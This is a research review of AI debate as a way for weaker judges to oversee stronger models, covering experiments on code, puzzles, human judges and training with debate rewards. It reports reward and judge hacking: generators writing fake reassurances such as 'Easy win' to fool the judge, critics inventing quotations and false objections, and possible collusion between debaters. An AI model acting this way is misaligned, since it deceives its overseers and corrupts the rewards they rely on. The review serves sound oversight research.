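*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended these experiments to mathematics, code, logic and questions with images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question without a debate. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

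### Debates about answers the judge can check

Elasky and colleagues asked when debate helps if no information is hidden from the judge. A generator solves a problem, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution. The critic is free to agree, so neither has to defend a position it would reject. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge labels the solution right or wrong. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the generator defends its solution alone.

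The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks, graded by hidden tests, and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, a solver infers a rule from a few examples and must produce the exact grid that follows from it.

Most solutions were right, so a judge who accepted everything would have had fairly high accuracy. The main measure is therefore *macro-F1*, which treats right and wrong solutions as two classes of equal weight. For each class,

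F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For the class of wrong solutions, a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a miss is a wrong one that it accepts, and a false alarm is a right one that it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 70 per cent, but its F1 scores are 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 63 of the right solutions and 12 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 81 per cent and a macro-F1 of 0.76.

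The table shows the percentage of verdicts each judge got wrong and how often the critic wrongly agreed or disagreed. The last column gives the gain of full debate over consultancy in macro-F1 points, with its 95 per cent interval.

| Debater and judge | Judge, solution only | Judge, consultancy | Critic | Judge, one critique | Judge, full debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 21.7 | 19.5 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 12.1 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
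| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 24.2 | 19.2 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 37.0 | 30.3 | 21.9 | 20.0 | 19.3 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 16.7 | 18.1 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 16.9 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 25.1 | 23.6 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 22.4 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped three pairings and made no measurable difference to the other two, though a gain of up to about three to five points could have gone undetected in those two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain falls to 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues summarise the three gains as 7 to 16 points.

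The improvement came mostly from fewer false acceptances. In the first pairing, the judge accepted about 61 per cent of the wrong programs after consultancy and about 33 per cent after debate. The share fell from about 49 to 22 per cent for the Gemini pairing and from about 70 to 47 per cent for the Claude pairing. The judges did not reject more correct programs in any of the three pairings. A developer who used the verdicts after debate as rewards would still have rewarded between a fifth and a half of the wrong programs.

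One-sided argument, by contrast, made the Claude judge more inclined to agree with the generator, whether or not the solution was right. When the judge read the generator's defence as well as its solution, it rejected fewer right solutions (2.5 per cent of all verdicts, down from 21.0) but accepted more wrong ones (27.7 per cent, up from 16.0).

### The critic-judge gap and the judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The first is a *critic-judge gap*, in which the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does from the solution alone. In the table, the critic's error rate was 11 to 15 points lower than the unaided judge's in the three pairings where debate helped. It was higher than the judge's in the gpt-oss pairing and barely lower in the last one.

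In all five pairings, including the two that gained nothing, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. This generator-verifier gap was therefore not enough to guarantee a gain. A critic may check far better than it solves and still add nothing useful for a judge that checks equally well.

The second condition is that the judge tests the critic's objection. In one contest problem, the program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The program treated any total of at least n, the number of nodes, as valid, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge in the first pairing reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic stated the correct minimum, the judge rederived it, built a three-node case that neither participant had tried, and rejected the program.

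The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. The program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge then wrote a table in which the program had a nonexistent special rule for 0, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

To see how common each pattern was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and label whether the judge had done its own checking. Judges in the three pairings that gained had checked in 78 to 100 per cent of these verdicts, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 67 to 82 per cent without a critic and 16 to 31 per cent with one. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 61–67 per cent to 25–53 per cent. No person has verified these labels, so the sharp fall is more reliable than the exact rates.

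Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Three gained and two did not, so a measure unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three above the two, and the researchers considered several measures. The pairings that gained were also the most capable. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, so the experiment did not test what happens when only one holds.

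The table also leaves unclear what the judge contributed. In the three pairings that gained, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly and had nearly the same labels. A judge is worth having when the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment did not test that, because its prompts described a collaborative review in which both participants could win.

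### One critique instead of a debate

Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the three pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict after a single critique as after the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. In the smaller Qwen pairing, rebuttals changed many verdicts, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but the judge was no more accurate afterwards.

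A single critique is also cheaper than a full debate. Elasky and colleagues estimate that on the puzzles, with the Claude models, one critique and a verdict cost $0.76 per question, compared with $1.55 for a full debate. These estimates exclude the cost of the first solution, which every format shares. The rebuttals may still be useful in training, which the experiment did not cover.

To test whether debate beat consultancy merely because a second model did more work, Elasky and colleagues ran two consultants, each of which produced and defended its own program. They compared this setup with a single consultant, not with debate. Adding the second consultant raised macro-F1 from 69.5 to 71.7 with the larger Qwen pairing, which could be chance, and lowered it from 69.4 to 63.8 with the smaller pairing. Debate scored 83.3 with the larger pairing on nearly the same problems, which suggests that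 extra work does not explain the gain. The smaller pairing's results are little evidence either way, because debate had not helped there. The researchers did not run this test on the puzzles.

The token counts are better evidence. One critique and a verdict used about 30,600 tokens per problem with the larger Qwen pairing, compared with about 38,000 for full consultancy. The single critique used fewer tokens than consultancy in all five pairings, yet it led to far fewer wrong verdicts in the three that gained.

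### A stronger judge or a better prompt

The gain also depends on how well the judge does alone. Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts for the larger Qwen pairing with a stronger judge (the same model as the debaters) and with a simpler prompt. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the generator's defence and construct its own check. The table gives macro-F1 in points, with gains calculated before rounding.

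| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Sceptical | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simple | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Sceptical | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simple | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The debate scores hardly moved, so nearly all of the change came from consultancy. Half of the original gain disappeared when the smaller judge received a better prompt. The sceptical prompt seems to have encouraged that judge to invent faults. In one case, it rejected a correct program because of a bug that a line in the program prevented. However, the simple prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of its verdicts came back in a format that software could not read.

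A builder who can use the strongest model as the judge has little to gain from debate on these problems. Debate is more interesting when the judge has to be weaker, for instance when a person is judging.

### People as judges

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues used questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research that it later abandoned. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, with three speeches of up to 100 words for each side. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

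The study had 507 participants in five experiments, but the main result comes from 92 of them. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it (p = .028). The debate corrected 19 people and misled four. Since the question had two options and this group started below chance, the final score is less impressive than the rise. Its 95 per cent interval, about 47 to 68 per cent, includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

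Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing the question. The table includes them, and its combined row adds up the published results.

| What people read | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
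| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The combined figures show a gain of about 10 points, smaller than the headline gain, but they are firmer evidence that these debates helped, because the debates corrected 58 people and misled 25. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged and raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. The researchers assigned each consultant its answer, so this was the weaker form of the consultancy baseline.

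Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same topic. Of these, 58.4 per cent answered correctly, compared with 50.6 per cent on the original question before the debate. The test against chance gave p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, so the experiment does not show transfer. Carro and colleagues base their suggestion on the similarity between 58.4 per cent and the 57.6 per cent accuracy of people who answered the question they had read about. But the interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so accuracy could still be much lower on related questions.

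Combining people's verdicts looked promising. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, weighted by stated confidence. The groups' verdicts were right 45.8 per cent of the time before the debate and 65.3 per cent after it (p = .028). Unweighted majority votes improved by the same amount, from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, and after the debate they were right in only two fewer groups than the weighted votes.

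Confidence was somewhat informative, since people who rated theirs at 75 or more after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent overall. Discussing the question with one another did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before they talked and 62.2 per cent afterwards.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of more familiar disputes, Rahman and colleagues recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change. Debate again did better than consultancy, although accuracy improved less than in the 2026 experiment, where it started lower.

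### Persuasion that has nothing to do with the truth

A debate can also persuade people for bad reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten the speeches of one side, sometimes the truthful one, to exploit a known bias in human judgement.

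The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). If only the dishonest debater used manipulation, the accuracy of a judge who was otherwise right 60 per cent of the time would fall to about 51 per cent, cancelling most of the gain that Carro and colleagues found. The effects of the four kinds of manipulation ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

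The debates covered only four stories. Liu and colleagues had also kept only manipulations that changed at least one model judge's verdict and changed none in the opposite direction, so an ordinary debater's rhetoric may have less effect, although a debater that had practised against human judges might have more.

### Models as judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to language models. Before reading anything, most of the larger models already answered 85 to 93 per cent of the questions correctly. After reading the debates, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, slightly below chance.

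The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false view of the topic, to imitate people with mistaken beliefs. After debate, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by about seven points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about ten. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve, and when told to hold the false view, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. Consultancy instead moved this model away from its assigned view, raising its accuracy from 11 to 21 per cent when it held the false view and lowering it from 92 to 75 per cent when it held the true one. It appears to have deferred to a lone adviser but used a debate to find support for the view it had been given.

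Letting a panel of models discuss a verdict did not reliably make it more accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Discussion helped only in panels of seven that mixed different models, where it raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The members of those panels also had different personas, so the gain may not come from the mixture of models.

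### Why people and models may differ

Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. Their human judges knew little about mirror molecules or exascale computers, so almost any accurate fact was new to them. The large models' training data probably contained the same facts, so debate added little. This fits the experiments with hidden texts, where model judges could not know the answer in advance and benefited from debate.

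That explanation does not account for Gemma-3-4B, which had plenty to learn but got worse. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that a judge can also be too weak to assess the arguments. A useful judge might therefore need to be weaker than the debaters, but not by too much. Human judges fit this account poorly, however, if the gap between them and the debaters is the largest of all, as Carro and colleagues assume.

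The people and the models also held different kinds of mistaken belief. A participant who thought supersonic aircraft impossible could drop the idea. The models had instructions to answer from an assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its false view may have been following the first instruction. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, models with assigned personas did better than both people and models without personas, which suggests that results depend heavily on how researchers induce a belief.

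The task also matters, and may explain why some model judges gained so much in the code and puzzle experiment. A judge can trace a program on a new input or compare a proposed rule with the examples. If the debaters dispute a fact and the judge has no source to consult, it can only decide which debater sounds more credible. Nobody has tested both people and models as judges on both kinds of question, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the judge and how much from the task.

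### An audit before deployment

These results suggest testing the critic and the judge before running a debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between them on a small labelled sample of the questions the system will face, and using debate only where the critic does better than the judge.

1. Check the answer key. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90 per cent of the wrong programs after debate and 30 per cent when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and vague task descriptions. A later review, done mostly by models, flagged problems in 57 per cent of the tasks.
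2. Give the judge its best prompt and let it label the answers alone, then have the critic label the same answers. Suppose that on 400 answers the critic is right on 60 that the judge gets wrong, and wrong on 28 that the judge gets right. The gap is 32/400, or 8 points, with an interval from about 3 to 13.
3. Show the judge each answer with one critique, and count separately how often it follows sound objections and mistaken ones. A judge that follows 90 per cent of the sound ones and 85 per cent of the mistaken ones is hardly checking anything.
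4. Repeat the previous step with a critic instructed to mislead. A judge that merely copies an honest critic will pass the earlier steps and fail this one.
5. Add rebuttals only if they reduce wrong verdicts, particularly false acceptances, by enough to justify the cost.

If the critic is no stronger than the judge, improving the critic is more promising than lengthening the debate. If the critic is stronger but the judge accepts mistaken objections as readily as sound ones, the judge needs a different prompt or a tool, such as one that runs programs, or should be replaced with another model.

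The audit needs known answers, so for open problems a builder can only run it on the most similar questions that someone can grade, such as older research problems that experts have since settled. None of these experiments has tested whether a critic's lead on those questions carries over to open problems.

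## Training models with debate as the reward

The debaters in the last section's experiments did not learn from the judge's verdicts. If a developer uses those verdicts as a reward, the generator learns to do whatever earns better verdicts, and a judge that was reliable at the start may become less so. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) carries this risk because its reward is a model's verdict. Training with debate adds a critic that learns to oppose the generator.

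### Why a fixed judge stops being reliable

Suppose a judge normally accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, but accepts 95 per cent of answers, right or wrong, that claim an independent check confirmed the result. If only one answer in a hundred makes that claim, the judge will look reliable in a test.

On hard questions that the generator gets right 20 per cent of the time, its average reward starts at about 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. Learning to solve every question would raise the reward to 0.90. Learning to make the false claim would raise it to 0.95 and is much easier. As the generator makes the claim more often, the verdict becomes a weaker indicator of whether the answer is right.

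*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing the task better, and *judge hacking* is reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors. In a 2026 blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent.

An opposing critic could stop such tricks from earning a high reward. In the example, the critic receives only 0.05 when the answer contains the false claim, so it has much to gain from an objection that exposes the claim. Once the critic learns to make such an objection, the generator has to find another trick or solve the problem. But the critic also gains when the judge rejects a right answer, so the verdict stays useful only while objections to wrong answers persuade the judge more often than objections to right ones.

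### Debate against a single generator

Early attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, using self-play, in which a model trains against itself. The debaters argued about two-option reading comprehension questions and had to defend the wrong option half the time. The experiment could therefore show that judging improved, but not whether a generator would learn to answer correctly more often.

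Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to solve competition-style mathematics problems, as the generator, and to object to the solutions, as the critic. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. It read the solution and the critique, but neither player's private reasoning, and decided whether the final answer was right.

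The system sampled the judge eight times for each debate. If a share r of the votes accepted the answer, the generator received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r. For example, six acceptances out of eight gave the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

On its own, the judge model solved 66.7 per cent of the validation problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might surpass the older one that supervises it. Kenton and colleagues compared training by debate, by RLAIF without a critic, and by rewarding answers that matched the answer key. In the first two, they used the key only to measure progress.

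For each problem, the training procedure chose one turn at random, kept a single version of the earlier turns, and sampled several versions of the chosen turn. Differences in reward then came mostly from that turn.

To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts, and FN the right ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

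Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 63 of those and 12 of the wrong ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.53. If the generator then learns to write more persuasively without getting more answers right, the judge might accept 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The average reward, which is the share of answers accepted, rises from 0.75 to 0.96, while the MCC falls to 0.20.

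In the baseline without a critic, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak.

Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 74.7 per cent with debate, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent with true answers as the reward. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7,

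or about 45 per cent, of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers.

Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point higher peak. On a task without known answers, a developer cannot see accuracy fall, so cannot tell when to stop training. A method that stays at its peak accuracy is therefore much safer to run for a long time than one that reaches a similar peak and then gets worse.

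The size of the lead is also uncertain, as the published figures imply a 95 per cent interval of about 0.7 to 3.5 points. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that treating several answers to the same problem as independent makes their statistics overconfident. The 45 per cent figure is less certain still, because the score for true answers came from a single run.

Debate also took longer to reach its peak. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the generator.

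Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the generator learned to exploit the judge even faster. Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of the problems and compared results on training and validation problems. Models rewarded for true answers did much worse on the validation problems, while models rewarded by the judge showed a smaller drop in reward. This suggests that tricks may spread so easily because they can fool the judge on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific.

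### What the models learned to write

Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or an imagined critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its responses contained such comments, and by 60 per cent of the way through, almost all did. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The generator answered 128, on the assumption that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. But letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive after some of the others have been typed, so the right answer is 704. The response also included the statements "Bob can't find flaws"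 (Bob is the critic's name in the prompts) and "Easy win", and the judge accepted it.

With debate, the generator did not develop these imitations, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. In one late debate, it gave a minimum value that no positive numbers could produce. The critic pointed out that the equation behind this value had only one of the three real roots required, and the judge rejected the answer.

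Many critiques were less useful. Some identified steps the generator had skipped, but others quibbled over wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, because the reward favoured objections.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because developers would deploy only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues a case whether or not it is true. But they were disappointed that the critic used capitals and bold text and demanded that the judge rule against the generator.

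### When a rebuttal helps

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by disabling its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline now deteriorated fastest, and debate with one critique lasted longer. Adding a rebuttal from the generator worked best, bringing accuracy close to what one critique had achieved with the standard judge. Preliminary runs with the standard judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal.

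When Elasky and colleagues tested debate without training, rebuttals added almost nothing. The results with training agree for the standard judge but differ for the weakened one, probably because of what the critic had learned. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator can point this out in a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues' critics were not trained to win, and their prompts described a collaborative review, so they probably made fewer false objections.

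A builder who drops rebuttals after testing prompted critics may need to restore them once critic training begins. A direct test would compare verdicts with and without a rebuttal, using critics from late in training.

Rebuttals also gave the generator another chance to manipulate the judge. The generator used capital letters, bold text and accusations against the critic, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics with a rebuttal than without one.

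### Instructions to mislead

In another test, the generator was prompted to give a convincing wrong answer. Accuracy started much lower, and early responses sometimes revealed this instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training brought peak accuracy close to its usual level with or without a critic, and debate again kept the judge more reliable.

Kenton and colleagues also tested the weakened judge with a critic told to mislead. Peak accuracy stayed roughly the same, but the judge's verdicts were worse, and the critic kept inventing errors throughout training. Under this reward, it was apparently easier for the generator to win by solving the problem than by deceiving the judge.

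Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a tendency learned in earlier training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate reward only if both sides try to win, and models that were already misaligned could instead collude to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training before models reach that point.

### Critics that exploit the judge

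All the successful runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 visible words and penalised it for exceeding the limit. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew long, and the critic soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer arguments. Accuracy collapsed in these runs. If the judge rejects nearly every answer, the generator gets almost no information about which answers are better.

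A word limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error fully. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Without an answer key, developers could still notice that a critic wins every debate, but they would find it harder to tell whether the limit they chose had preserved accuracy.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

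Both can happen at once because the generator learns from differences between rewards. Suppose a judge accepts 90 of 100 right answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones. After the critic learns to attack every answer harshly, the judge accepts only 20 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Its MCC falls from 0.61 to 0.23, but a right answer is still four times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. The generator can keep improving, although the smaller difference in acceptance rates makes learning noisier. However, the judge's verdicts are no longer reliable enough for checking answers.

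The experiments also differed in difficulty. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model could already solve most of them, and the judge could assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. That experiment also used more capable models and updated all of the policy's weights.

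These differences may explain some of the disagreement, but the critic in the Google DeepMind experiment also exploited the judge until the researchers limited its output. Both experiments are therefore evidence that the critic can become the main source of judge hacking.

Basing the reward on a theorem may not prevent such problems either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou train language models with the prover-estimator rules described earlier and present the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

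### Whether the critic has to learn

Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that did not learn. In preliminary runs, these critics did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse, so the researchers concluded that the critic must train alongside the generator. They do not identify the cause, but one likely reason is that a fixed critic and a fixed judge form another fixed source of reward. If the generator finds a kind of error that the critic misses, nothing in training corrects it.

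In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment came to a different result using a cheaper substitute for training. For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker judge scored the resulting debates. *Best-of-n* selection draws n solutions at random, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score. With n at 10, the top-scoring solution of 50 has a chance of

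1 − (49/50)¹⁰ = 18 per cent,

compared with 2 per cent for a single draw. The same method can favour the critiques that damage a solution most. This let the researchers strengthen the generator and the critic separately.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both debaters on 28 hard questions. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic removed this effect. Selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference on programs, ARC puzzles or formal proofs in Lean. A rebuttal round raised accuracy on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

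When the generator was given as many thinking tokens as the longest debate used, it did worse than debate on programs and puzzles but better on the proofs.

One wrong program shows how much the judge depended on the critique. The program used a formula for the expected length of a random walk that happened to match the sample input. When a weak critique included checks of several small cases and reported no mismatch, the judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being right. The judge's estimate fell to zero with a stronger critique, which listed the formula's result in one small case as 6 and the true value as 4. The true value is 5, so the judge relied on a faulty calculation to reject a program that was in fact wrong.

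These results are weaker evidence against training the critic than they may appear. Selecting from 50 solutions cannot teach the generator new ways to fool the critic or let it reuse them on other questions, so it may not reveal which errors a fixed critic misses. Gould and colleagues suggest that stronger critics might matter once the generator has learned to exploit the prompted debate. They also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, though the debates still cost about $500 per question. With that reasoning off, critics often announced errors and then withdrew them.

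According to a follow-up comment on the study, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging critique added little in most settings. A developer could try averaging before training a critic.

Training a critic to persuade the judge of the truth is hard even when the correct answers are known. Kenton and colleagues kept the generator's solutions fixed and first rewarded the critic for classifying them correctly itself, much as in the critic training described earlier, and it learned to do this reasonably well. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy, or that the judge may not change its verdict readily enough.

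All these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton are mainly interested in tasks without them, such as open-ended research or writing maintainable code, where a false but plausible objection may be harder for a judge to dismiss.

### Rewarding models for good peer debate

Peer debate has no judge to persuade, so training can directly target how well a model uses other answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* uses a mathematical model to predict that debate would help if each language model's private criticism favoured correct answers, and proposes Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL) to train that ability.

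SDRL first has the model answer a mathematics problem eight times. It then puts two of those answers in a new prompt and has the model answer again. In the version that worked best, the two answers give the most common and second most common results. For the coat problem, the model might have to choose between worked solutions ending in £96 and £100. The two appear in random order, so the model cannot learn to always pick the first. Every answer from both stages gets a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

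The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of this version and of ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the first answers, on four sets of mathematics problems. Each debate had five copies of a model and one round of revision.

| Model | Training | One answer | Vote among five | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 30.8 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SDRL | 32.3 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
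| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 51.1 | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | SDRL | 52.4 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 52.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | SDRL | 56.3 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Debate barely changed the two larger models' scores after ordinary training, but after SDRL it raised their voting scores by 3.5 and 4.9 points. SDRL also improved single answers, so a developer may benefit from it without running debates.

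Part of the gain may come from extra training data, since SDRL generates up to twice as many answers per problem. The table also does not show that debate is the best use of the trained model. With the 8B model, a vote among four answers scored 88.4 per cent on MATH500, while a debate that produced ten answers scored 88.2. On the other three sets, a vote among 32 answers scored higher than debate, but the numbers of answers differed too much for a fair comparison.

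Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, train separate generators and critics from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each critic reads three generators' answers and writes its own. Its training signal is

2 × (correct − share of generators that were right) + length term,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the length term favours short right answers. Leaving that term aside, a critic earns 2 for finding the right answer when every generator missed it, and nothing for agreeing when they were all right. If it spoils an answer they all had right, it loses 2.

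In a debate with three generators and three critics, accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.9 per cent for the original model to 41.9 per cent for critics trained with the new signal. Critics trained with the ordinary signal achieved most of that gain, reaching 41.1 per cent, and the 0.8-point difference was not statistically significant (p = .095).

Basic theory would predict a small difference. Like the change-in-accuracy reward that Xi and colleagues tried, the new signal only subtracts a number that the critic cannot affect. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, subtracting such a number changes only how noisy the learning is.

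Pulici and colleagues put more weight on how often critics corrected the generators, which happened on 19.6 per cent of questions. But the rate was 18.5 per cent with the original model, and 19.3 per cent with another variant whose overall accuracy was lower than the original's. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared the system, which generates about 34,000 tokens per question, with voting that uses the same amount of compute.

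*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model without an answer key. Several models debate each question until they agree, or a majority vote decides the answer if they reach a limit first. A single model then trains on the same questions and receives 2 points for matching the debate's answer, plus smaller amounts for format and brevity. After training, it answers alone, so users don't have to run a debate for every question.

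One round of this training raised accuracy across six models by an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus, a harder version of a school mathematics test set. The trained models also beat three-model debates by 2.4 points. Gains were less consistent on other test sets. On the original school mathematics set, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7 to 88.3 per cent, and on a set of science questions, the trained models did about as well as the debates. Models with fewer than 3 billion parameters lost accuracy in a second round of training.

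A model trained with this reward also learns the debate's mistakes. If the generators wrongly agree on £96 for the coat, the model receives the full reward for giving that answer. Srivastava and colleagues compare their method only with the original models and with debate, so its gain over ordinary reinforcement learning is unknown. The most useful comparison would be with a model rewarded for matching a plain majority vote, because it would show whether the debate contributed anything to the training.
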